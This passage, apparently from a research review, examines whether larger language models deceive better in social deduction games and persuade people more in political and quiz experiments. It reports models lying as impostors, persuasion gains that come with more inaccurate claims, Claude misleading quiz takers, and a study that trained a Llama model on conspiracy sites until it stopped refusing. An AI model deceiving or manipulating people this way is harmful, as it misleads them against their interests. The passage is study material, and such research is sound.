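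Researchers also have to choose whether to vary the size of the persuader, the listener or both. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) used four chat models from the Qwen 1.5 family, with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model acted as both persuader and listener with the others, which separates the effect of the persuader's size from that of the listener's. But Roy measures how far a listener's answers moved with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is never negative, so the score doesn't show the direction of the change. A listener that hardens its view against an argument can therefore score as high as one that gives in.

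The last requirement is enough games. Suppose one model wins 45% of its games as the deceiver and another wins 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, each model has to play n games:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 games per model. Halving the gap to 5 points quadruples the number of games to about 1,560. These totals include only games in which the model plays the deceiver.

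### Four families, 640 games

The tournament in *Among Them* meets several of these requirements. Idziejczak and colleagues took a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 405 billion parameters. Each model played the impostor in ten games against crewmates run by each of the eight models, including itself, for a total of 80 games per impostor and 640 overall. The impostors won 252 games (39.4%).

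The larger models did not win more. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results, gave a p-value of 0.991, meaning that if size had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur 99% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, was the most successful, winning 41 of its 80 games as the impostor and 100 of its 150 games overall. GPT-4o, a large model, won the fewest games (60).

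Haiku's lead as the impostor could be luck. If all eight models were equally good, the top scorer would still reach 41 wins about one time in eight.

The two sizes finished nearly level, as the p-value indicates, but this doesn't prove they are equally good. Only 320 of the 640 games matched a small model against a large one, and the rest couldn't favor either size. For an even split of those 320 games, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the larger models' true share of wins against the smaller ones could be anywhere from 44.5% to 55.5%. Comparisons between individual models are even less precise. With 80 games each as the impostor, the margin of error on the difference between Haiku and Sonnet is about 15 points, and a single pairing of ten games has a margin of about 31.

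Total wins also mix the two roles. Suppose a large model wins 40 of 80 games as the impostor and 40 of 80 as the crewmates, while a small one wins 25 and 55. Both have 80 wins, although the large model is a much better impostor. In the real totals, GPT-4o came last mainly because it won so few games as the crewmates, and the best crewmate was another large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 64 wins in 80.

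Even the impostor wins may not reflect lying. GPT-4o pretended to do chores in 76% of its rounds as the impostor, and its games often reached the round limit, where the crewmates win in this version. Haiku pretended in only 28% of its rounds, so it may have won more by killing sooner. GPT-4o's slow style might have hurt it less under the rules that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used in *Among Us*, where the impostors win when time runs out.

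The pairs also differ in more than size. Sonnet's frequent confessions probably come from its post-training, so its loss to Haiku can't be attributed to size alone. Llama is the only family in the tournament with published parameter counts. Idziejczak and colleagues single out its 405-billion-parameter version and Haiku as relatively good impostors.

To see how the models argued, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash tag the discussions with 25 persuasion techniques from psychology and rhetoric. The list includes appeals to logic, gaslighting (making others doubt what they saw), and lying and deception as separate entries. Gemini applied 23,571 tags and found every technique except humour, sarcasm and self-deprecation. Small and large models used almost the same number of techniques. Impostors relied more than crewmates on distraction, deception and projection (accusing others of what one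 has done oneself).

These counts are rough. On a sample of 11 games, the judge's agreement with people was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The counts also don't show whether the techniques worked. Players with more tagged phrases won less often (a correlation of −0.237), perhaps because a player under suspicion has more to answer.

### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

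Golechha and Garriga-Alonso avoid the problem of mixed roles by giving each model two ratings. They use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Every model starts at 1500. If an impostor has rating R and the crewmates have an average rating of C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((C − R) ÷ 400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the predicted probability that the impostor wins. For an impostor rated 1600 against crewmates averaging 1500, E is 0.64, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't. A similar calculation for crewmates gives the detection rating.

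Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models. They assigned models at random to the seven seats in each game, two of which were for impostors. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, had much higher deception ratings than the other models. Smaller models and models without this training detected deception about as well as the reasoning models did. The ratings also showed that newer models were better at deceiving but no better at detecting deception.

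The contrast between the two ratings may come partly from team size. An impostor is half of its team and a crewmate is a fifth, so a model has more influence on the result as an impostor. A strong model that is equally skilled in both roles will therefore have a deception rating further above the average than its detection rating, and will look like a better deceiver than detector. Comparing each model's rank in the two roles would be less sensitive to team size.

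The deception ratings don't isolate the effect of size, because the 18 models come from many developers. In a smaller experiment from the same study, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, played 400 games against Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion. Llama did better as the impostor and Phi-4 as the crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say this fits a trend of larger models being relatively more deceptive, but this experiment doesn't isolate size either, because it compares only one pair of models, which two companies trained differently.

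### Does a larger listener resist better?

A larger deceiver's advantage also depends on the listener. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested this in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* with yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. GPT-4o argued for the wrong answer each time, while the listener varied. After each of up to four arguments, the researchers asked the listener the question again, separately from the conversation.

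In the Llama family, the larger model resisted more often. The 70-billion-parameter model resisted on 21.7% of questions on average and the 3-billion-parameter model on 3.5%, though they belong to different releases (3.3 and 3.2). In Qwen 2.5, the smaller model resisted more often, with 49.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 32.5% for the 72-billion-parameter one. The two Qwen models resisted about equally on general facts, but on hate speech the smaller one resisted 61% of the time and the larger one 20%. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training explains the smaller model's resistance on hate speech.

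The published formula adds some doubt because it counts a question as resisted if the model had it wrong from the start, which would favour models that know less. But the smallest Llama scored only 1.5% on medicine. Under that formula, it would need to have answered at least 98.5% of the medical questions correctly before anyone argued with it, which is hard to believe of such a small model. The actual calculation probably left out the questions the model initially got wrong.

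### Leaderboards with newer models

Several public leaderboards cover more recent models. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a 2025 Werewolf contest that rated models separately as wolves and as villagers. Each pair of the seven models played ten matches, for a total of 210 games according to The Decoder, and GPT-5 came first. In Foaster's account, GPT-5 as a wolf controlled the discussion over several days, while the smaller GPT-5-mini could swing a vote but rarely kept a deception going into the second day.

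This is a rare comparison of how long two models from one family can keep up a lie. However, it relies on Foaster's interpretation of the games rather than a count, and each model played the wolves only about 30 times. On the same leaderboard, the lighter Grok 4 Fast has a higher rating as a wolf than Grok 4 (1242 against 1134).

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran far more games (31,472) with eight models available in early 2026, two from each of four developers. The next table also gives the models' poker results, measured as winnings per 100 hands in units of the big blind, a compulsory bet.

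| Pair, with the higher-tier model first | Werewolf Elo, all roles | Poker winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 151 and 124 | −15 and +5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 110 and 96 | +18 and +13 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | 122 and 0 | +47 and −95 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 and 50 | +27 and −19 |

The higher-tier model did better at Werewolf in three of the four pairs, but two of the three gaps are small. Gemini 3 Pro led Gemini 3 Flash by 27 points, which means Pro's side won about 54% of the time when the two were on opposite sides. Opus's side won 52% of the time against Sonnet's. GPT-5.2 had a much larger lead over GPT-5 mini, but it is also a later release. The paper gives no parameter counts, so tier is only a stand-in for size.

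These Elo ratings combine all the roles, so they have the same weakness as the totals in *Among Them*. However, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also calculated how a team's chances change when one model replaces another in a given role. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro improved the team's chances in every role, including werewolf. GPT-5 mini had strongly negative scores in every role. At least in the Gemini family, the larger model therefore had some advantage as a deceiver, but it was also a better villager.

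The models rank differently at poker than at Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro lost money while Flash made a little, and the researchers think a large part of the reason was that Pro folded too readily. Grok 4 ranked near the bottom at Werewolf but was among the three best poker players. A model that does well in one game of hidden information can do badly in another, so a size effect found only in Werewolf may not apply to deception in general.

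Clocktower Radio is a leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf but more complicated, with a Good team and an Evil team. Two models play each match twice, swapping sides, and the site reports a separate win rate for each side. By the start of May 2026 it listed 25 entries. Some were the same model with different reasoning settings, so they differed only in how much the model reasoned before acting, not in size. The table gives win rates as Evil, with the number of matches in brackets.

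| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44% (64) | 63% (82) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23% (47) | 38% (29) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% (62) | 41% (73) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29% (96) | 37% (87) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% (82) | 30% (57) |

Win rates were higher with more reasoning in four of the five cases. Only the gap for GPT-5.2 exceeds its margin of error, and the entries didn't all face the same opponents. Still, a 19-point gain with no added parameters is larger than most of the differences between small and large models in the same family.

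In *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, Bauer (2025) tested step-by-step reasoning prompts and a private memory in Secret Hitler, without training the models to reason. Neither addition helped, and win rates in the fascist roles fell by up to 23.2%. Using a large model did not guarantee good play either. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, matched the votes of expert human players 59.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a simple rule-based program.

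Clocktower Radio's figures partly support the idea that newer models deceive better. Kimi K2.6 won 74% of its games as Evil, while its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, won 42%, a gap well above the margin of error. OpenAI's models did not improve as steadily, since GPT-5.2 won 63% at its medium setting and the later GPT-5.5 won 54%.

Comparisons between larger and smaller models of the same generation also conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 55% of its games as Evil, compared with about 34% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite across both settings. But the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 46%, even on a low reasoning setting, compared with 42% for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither this leaderboard nor *Game Arena* can separate the effect of size from that of release date.

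### Weighing the positive and null results

Sample size explains some of the disagreement between these studies. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the smallest gap that each study had an 80% chance of detecting when win rates are near 50%. The figures assume that the organisers assigned the deceiver's role evenly.

| Study | Games per model as deceiver | Smallest gap it would probably detect |
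|---|---|---|
| Foaster | About 30 | 36 points |
| Clocktower Radio, typical entry | About 50 | 28 points |
| *Among Them*, one model against another | 80 | 22 points |
| *Among Us* | About 230 | 13 points |
| *Among Them*, all small against all large | 320 per size | 11 points |
| *Game Arena* | About 7,900 | 2 points |

*Among Them* could easily have missed an advantage like Gemini 3 Pro's over Flash. If large models really won 54% of their games against small ones, a study with 320 such games would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time. This comparison slightly understates *Among Them*'s chance of detecting an advantage, because each model there ran a whole side, while a model in *Game Arena* shared its side with others, which dilutes its influence. The null result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from size, at least in total wins and for models from 2024,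 but not against a small one.

The positive results have a different weakness that more games can't fix, which is that they don't separate a model's size from its generation or training. The 18 of 24 comparisons that favoured the more advanced killers in *Hoodwinked* depended on a single jump between generations. The trend in *Among Us* follows release dates and reasoning training, and the widest gap between models from the same family in *Game Arena* is between two different releases. When models from the same family were released closer together, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, were one point apart as mafiosos in Mini-Mafia.

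Size probably helps a deceiver somewhat, because the larger model in a family does better in most comparisons. But the benefit looks small enough for differences in training to outweigh it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did better as the impostor than a larger Claude model that kept confessing. GPT-5.2 also became a much more successful Evil player when it had more time to reason, with no change in size.

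## Measuring how far models change people's opinions, and what size adds

In the games that compare model sizes, models also play the listeners, so the games don't measure how well larger models persuade people. Researchers test that with survey experiments, which measure opinions instead of votes.

### How the experiment works

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 models. All three follow the same steps.

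1. Each participant rates their agreement with statements about one political issue from 0 to 100, and explains the rating in writing.
2. A program assigns the participant at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. People in the treatment group chat with a model that has instructions to argue for a fixed position. They have to stay for two turns and can go on for ten. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes.
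4. Everyone rates the same statements again.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's. The difference is the persuasive effect.

Ratings can drift without the model's influence, because people may reconsider after explaining their view or answer less carefully the second time. Since people were assigned to groups at random, both groups should drift by about the same amount, and the subtraction removes this drift.

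*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had its control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so its measured effects don't include anything that comes from simply chatting with an AI. Comparison with a control group doesn't remove the effect of politeness, though. Participants who sense that the researchers hope to change their minds may report a bigger change than they feel, and people in a control group are under no such pressure. In *Levers*, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect was still there a month later, which is some evidence that politeness isn't the whole explanation.

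These experiments need many participants because the differences between models are small. If final ratings typically differ by about 20 points (an illustrative figure) from what the initial ratings predict, researchers need about 2,500 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.6-point difference between two models.

### Why a conversation moves people more than a message

Some participants in *Levers* read a 200-word message instead of chatting. According to the version of the paper accepted by the journal *Science*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues added several baselines, GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's had an effect of 6.9. A conversation added 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. (The paper describes GPT-4o's gain as 41%, but 2.94 ÷ 6.1 is 48%.)

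In a conversation, the model can respond to the participant's own doubts, but it also writes far more text than in a single message. The 2026 experiments suggest that the amount of text matters a great deal. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, so one reply was longer than the whole message in *Levers*. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly 50 words per reply and a human typing speed, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points, although the conversations had about as many turns. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some people a single message as long as a full conversation.

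Other researchers have found no advantage for conversation. In an experiment by Argyle and colleagues, a six-turn chat changed opinions no more than a single message did, and Havin and colleagues found a similar result (both are described in the survey by Noels and colleagues). *Levers* points out that such studies were smaller. A gap of three points is easy to miss with a few hundred people per group, so the smaller studies contradict *Levers* only if their margins of error exclude a gap of that size.

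### Two studies from 2024

In April 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Participants rated their support for a claim, such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated", from 1 to 7. They then read an argument of about 250 words for the claim and rated their support again. Five Claude models and a group of people wrote the arguments, which covered 56 claims. Three participants read each argument.

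Anthropic divided the models into a smaller "compact" class and a larger "frontier" class. In both classes, each new generation was more persuasive than the last, and Claude 3 Opus's arguments were about as persuasive as those written by people. Anthropic concluded that models become more persuasive as they get larger and more capable. But within each class it compared models by release date, and its post gives no parameter counts, so the trend could come from better post-training.

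The control was also weak. Participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their ratings, which shows that they didn't give in to just any argument. But people are already certain of such facts, so this control can't show how far ratings drift on questions they are unsure about.

Anthropic also found that the most persuasive arguments overall came from a prompt that allowed the models to invent facts and sources. When it used models to judge persuasiveness, their scores did not correlate well with people's judgements, which is a reason for caution about every deception game in which models are the only audience.

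Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, came closer to isolating size. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues, and showed them to some of their 25,982 American participants. All the open-weight models in the study got the same post-training. The average message moved opinion by 5.77 points compared with the control group, and the effect grew with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, N:

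gain in persuasive effect ≈ 1.26 × ln(N₂ ÷ N₁)

Doubling the parameters therefore adds 1.26 × 0.69, or about 0.9 points, and multiplying them by ten adds about 2.9. Going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters adds as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion, so each extra billion adds less than the one before. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, which are probably far larger.

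A logarithmic curve flattens without reaching a ceiling, but Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that persuasiveness would reach one because they attributed the effect of size to task completion. They scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 had no persuasive effect on average. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't reliably predict it either. The best models already had perfect task completion scores, so making them larger could not raise those scores.

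The explanation is plausible, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. Size and task completion also rise together, so they are hard to separate with only 24 models. The score stops at 3 and can't show differences among good models, so a larger model might still have other advantages. The prediction of a ceiling applied only to single messages.

If the explanation is right, larger models were more persuasive in this study mostly because they were more likely to write a relevant argument. Similarly, killers played by newer models in *Hoodwinked* may have avoided being voted out just by answering the accusation.

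### What ten times more computation adds

*Levers* repeated the size comparison with conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by the computation used in pre-training. The largest model, Grok-3, used about 64,000 times as much as the smallest, which has half a billion parameters. They gave most of the open-weight models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The other models kept their developers' post-training.

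| Models | Points added by ten times more computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open-weight models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row is the best evidence in this field that scale itself makes a model more persuasive. The interval is well above zero, and every model in the group had the same post-training, so post-training can't explain the result.

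For the developers' own models, the interval includes both zero and 1.83, so the estimate can't show that scale has stopped helping. The researchers also had to use outside estimates of scale for the OpenAI and xAI models, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI, and errors in those estimates tend to make the slope look flatter. The developers' models also cover a narrower range of scale, which makes any slope harder to measure.

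The slopes can be turned into predictions for particular models:

gain in persuasive effect ≈ slope × log₁₀(C₂ ÷ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computation used to train the smaller and the larger model. Meta trained the Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 51 times as much computation. That is about 1.7 tenfold increases (log₁₀ 51 ≈ 1.7). At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, the larger model should be about 3.1 points more persuasive.

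The measured effects roughly fit this. In the second experiment, with no extra training for persuasion, the 8-billion-parameter Llama moved opinion by about 6 points, and the average for the two sizes was 7.3. If both sizes talked to about the same number of people, the larger model moved opinion by about 8.6 points, or 2.6 more than the smaller one.

A change in post-training made a bigger difference than a tenfold increase in computation. The third experiment directly compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, and the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. The slope for all models is 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, so a developer would need 2.2 tenfold increases (3.50 ÷ 1.59), or about 160 times as much computation, to get the same gain from scale. The slope is uncertain, and its interval gives a range of 44 to about 1,900 times.

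The calculation assumes that both versions have the same scale, which is likely, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The newer GPT-4o also beat two models that are probably much larger. Its effect was 11.76 points, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for Grok-3.

The slopes in *Levers* are for scale, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. *Levers* treats Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B as almost equally large because Meta trained the Llama model on nearly four times as much text.

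### Training, prompts and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make the models more persuasive without making them larger. The next table compares these attempts with a tenfold increase in scale. The starting effects come from the *Science* version. For the tenfold increase, the figure is that version's estimate for the leading models of the time.

| Change | Starting effect | Points added |
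|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, developers' own models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | 7.3 | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's answers. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train it to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

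The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems, but GPT-4o, a much larger model, helped choose every reply the small Llama gave. The experiment doesn't show how well a small model would do with an equally small reward model. The method also added less to models that were already good. The researchers suggest that those models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

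Training the open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations didn't help. Giving the model personal details, such as the participant's initial view, age and party, never added more than one point.

Eight prompts told the models how to argue. The most effective asked for facts and evidence, and the second most effective added 1.37 points over an instruction just to be persuasive. Moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (starting by drawing out the listener's views) did worse than that plain instruction, though both are well regarded among researchers.

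The number of checkable claims in a conversation may explain much of this. Prompts that produced more claims tended to change opinions more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the prompts was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is very uncertain. The prompts also changed the tone and structure of the conversations, so the number of claims may not be the cause.

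### More persuasion, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims and rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. Of these claims, 81% scored above 50. Among the open-weight models with identical post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate.

Most of the other methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower than the older one's. The information prompt reduced the newer model's share from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5's from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Using the reward model lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but barely increased persuasiveness.

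False claims might make a model more persuasive, or they might be a by-product of trying to supply as many facts as possible. The researchers tested this by telling the largest Llama to use made-up information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims (2.5 points) but was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This is a weak test, since most of what people read stayed the same. Across all the conditions, though, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Both results are consistent with the errors being a by-product.

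Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and the model's accuracy ratings agreed well with theirs (a correlation of 0.84). But all 198 messages came from the older GPT-4o. Nobody tested whether the ratings were equally reliable for GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o, which had some of the largest drops.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal data could be. They used part of the data to find the most persuasive combinations and the rest to measure their effect, which was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, it was about 26 points. The models made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, and roughly 30% were inaccurate.

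### Newer models and the dispute over facts

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven more recent models on 19,145 people. They used two US issues, a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Control participants watched a nonpolitical video or, in some cases, saw a blank page.

Their effects look much larger than those in *Levers*, but they are measured differently. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers turned each answer into support or no support. An effect of 20 points means that the share of participants who agreed with the model's side was 20 percentage points higher. Someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counts as a new supporter, but might move only 10 or 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

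In the first study, from August 2025, every model argued for the tuition policy or against the higher minimum wage. The models moved 20.3% of participants on tuition, while a campaign-style video with a human speaker moved 13.5%. The two groups did not get the same amount of argument, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical chat included over 600 words from the model.

The second study, from November 2025, had 6,157 participants and newer models. This time, each model argued against the participant's initial view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude led Grok by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4. All the models were more persuasive when arguing for a policy than against it. But the people who heard arguments for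 a policy were its opponents, and they may have been easier to move than its supporters.

Chen and colleagues' experiments don't test their conclusion that recent gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. The two studies gave participants different positions to consider, so comparing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 across them would mix the model's improvement with the change in design. The results also fit poorly with the idea that capability determines how models rank in persuasiveness. Grok 4, which the paper says scored well on a demanding test of expert knowledge, was the least persuasive model overall in the second study. In *Levers*, Grok-3 had the highest estimated computation but was less persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

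The clearest disagreement with *Levers* is about the effect of using facts. Chen and colleagues used the *Levers* information prompt word for word and found no overall benefit. The table shows the effects in percentage points, averaged over both issues.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
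| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| **November 2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

The paper reports that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. By the published standard errors, only GPT-4.1's loss is clearly larger than its margin of error. GPT-5's loss comes close, and two large drops for models from the same developer are unlikely to be a coincidence. The gains for Claude and Grok could all be due to chance.

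The prompt also affects which model looks most persuasive. In November, GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The paper describes the ranking of models as stable, but it is stable only when averaged over the two prompts.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they tested different models. That must be part of the reason, but the developer can't be the explanation, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gained the most from the same prompt in *Levers*. The choice of issues may also matter. *Levers* covered 707 political positions, and participants had probably thought little about many of them, while most Americans have already heard the arguments about immigration and the minimum wage. New facts should have less effect on people who already know the main ones.

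To look for other explanations, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relation to how far people's opinions moved. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive relation, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. The researchers acknowledge that a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already changed their mind, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion.

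### Other comparisons of size

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) offers less direct evidence about size. It reports that larger models are better persuaders, but it uses a game-theoretic test, not an opinion survey. The models it names as the best, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, also come from three different developers.

The survey by Noels and colleagues lists mixed results on whether larger models are more persuasive. In one experiment, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters wrote more persuasive justifications than the versions with 7 billion and 13 billion. In another, a 2-billion-parameter model trained to write posts that spread through a social network outperformed both a 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o. However, a post can spread without changing readers' minds, for example because it makes them angry.

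Pooling the published experiments hasn't settled the question either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The choice of model made no significant difference on its own, but together with the type of conversation and the subject area, it accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. This is weak evidence that the choice of model matters, because a formula with several factors can fit only 12 estimates closely by chance.

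The most recent experiment compares stages of training at a fixed size. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that someone had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then trained it on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. Their 835 American participants read texts from one of these three versions, GPT-4, or a neutral source.

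Training on Anthropic's arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than the conspiracy training alone did, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 (about 167 people per group). The last stage had no measurable effect. These results are nearly the opposite of those in *Levers*, where training on good examples had no effect, but using a model that had learned to tell strong replies from weak ones helped.

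The models' starting points may explain the difference. The Llama models in *Levers* could already hold an ordinary conversation, while this one had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites. Training on well-formed arguments may mainly have restored its ability to argue for the assigned position, the same ability that accounted for the size effect in 2024.

Dalmiere and colleagues also found that GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than the neutral text did. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 scaling study, in which a version of GPT-4 wrote some of the most persuasive messages. Something in the new set-up probably made GPT-4 less persuasive, perhaps the instructions or the way it tailored texts to each reader. Until the cause is known, the experiment is better evidence about training an 8-billion-parameter model than about how such a model compares with a larger one.

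## Whether false claims persuade, and how models compare with skilled people

Most political positions are neither true nor false, so a model can argue for one without lying. To test whether lies persuade people, researchers need questions with known answers and a model that argues for incorrect answers.

### A quiz with a partner who may mislead

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The quiz takers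 knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

The table shows the percentage of questions that quiz takers got right.

| Partner | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None (worked alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, both toward right answers and toward wrong ones. Whether its true arguments were more persuasive than its false ones depends on the measure. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, but many of them would have chosen the right answer anyway. Compared with working alone, Claude's true arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its false ones lowered it by 15.1. But accuracy could fall further than it could rise, because people working alone got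 70.2% of answers right and 29.8% wrong. Relative to those baselines, the true arguments were more persuasive. They corrected the equivalent of 41% of the wrong answers (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while the false ones reversed the equivalent of 22% of the right answers (15.1 ÷ 70.2).

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point per question. The decline came from the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had seen through one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, but there was no such drop after they had seen through a human persuader.

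In a follow-up experiment, quiz takers' accuracy also fell, by 17.5 points, when DeepSeek v3 argued for wrong answers. DeepSeek misled people more often than human persuaders had in the earlier experiment (34.7% against 28.2% on the question types common to both), but the two groups of quiz takers may have differed.

### What the listener already knows

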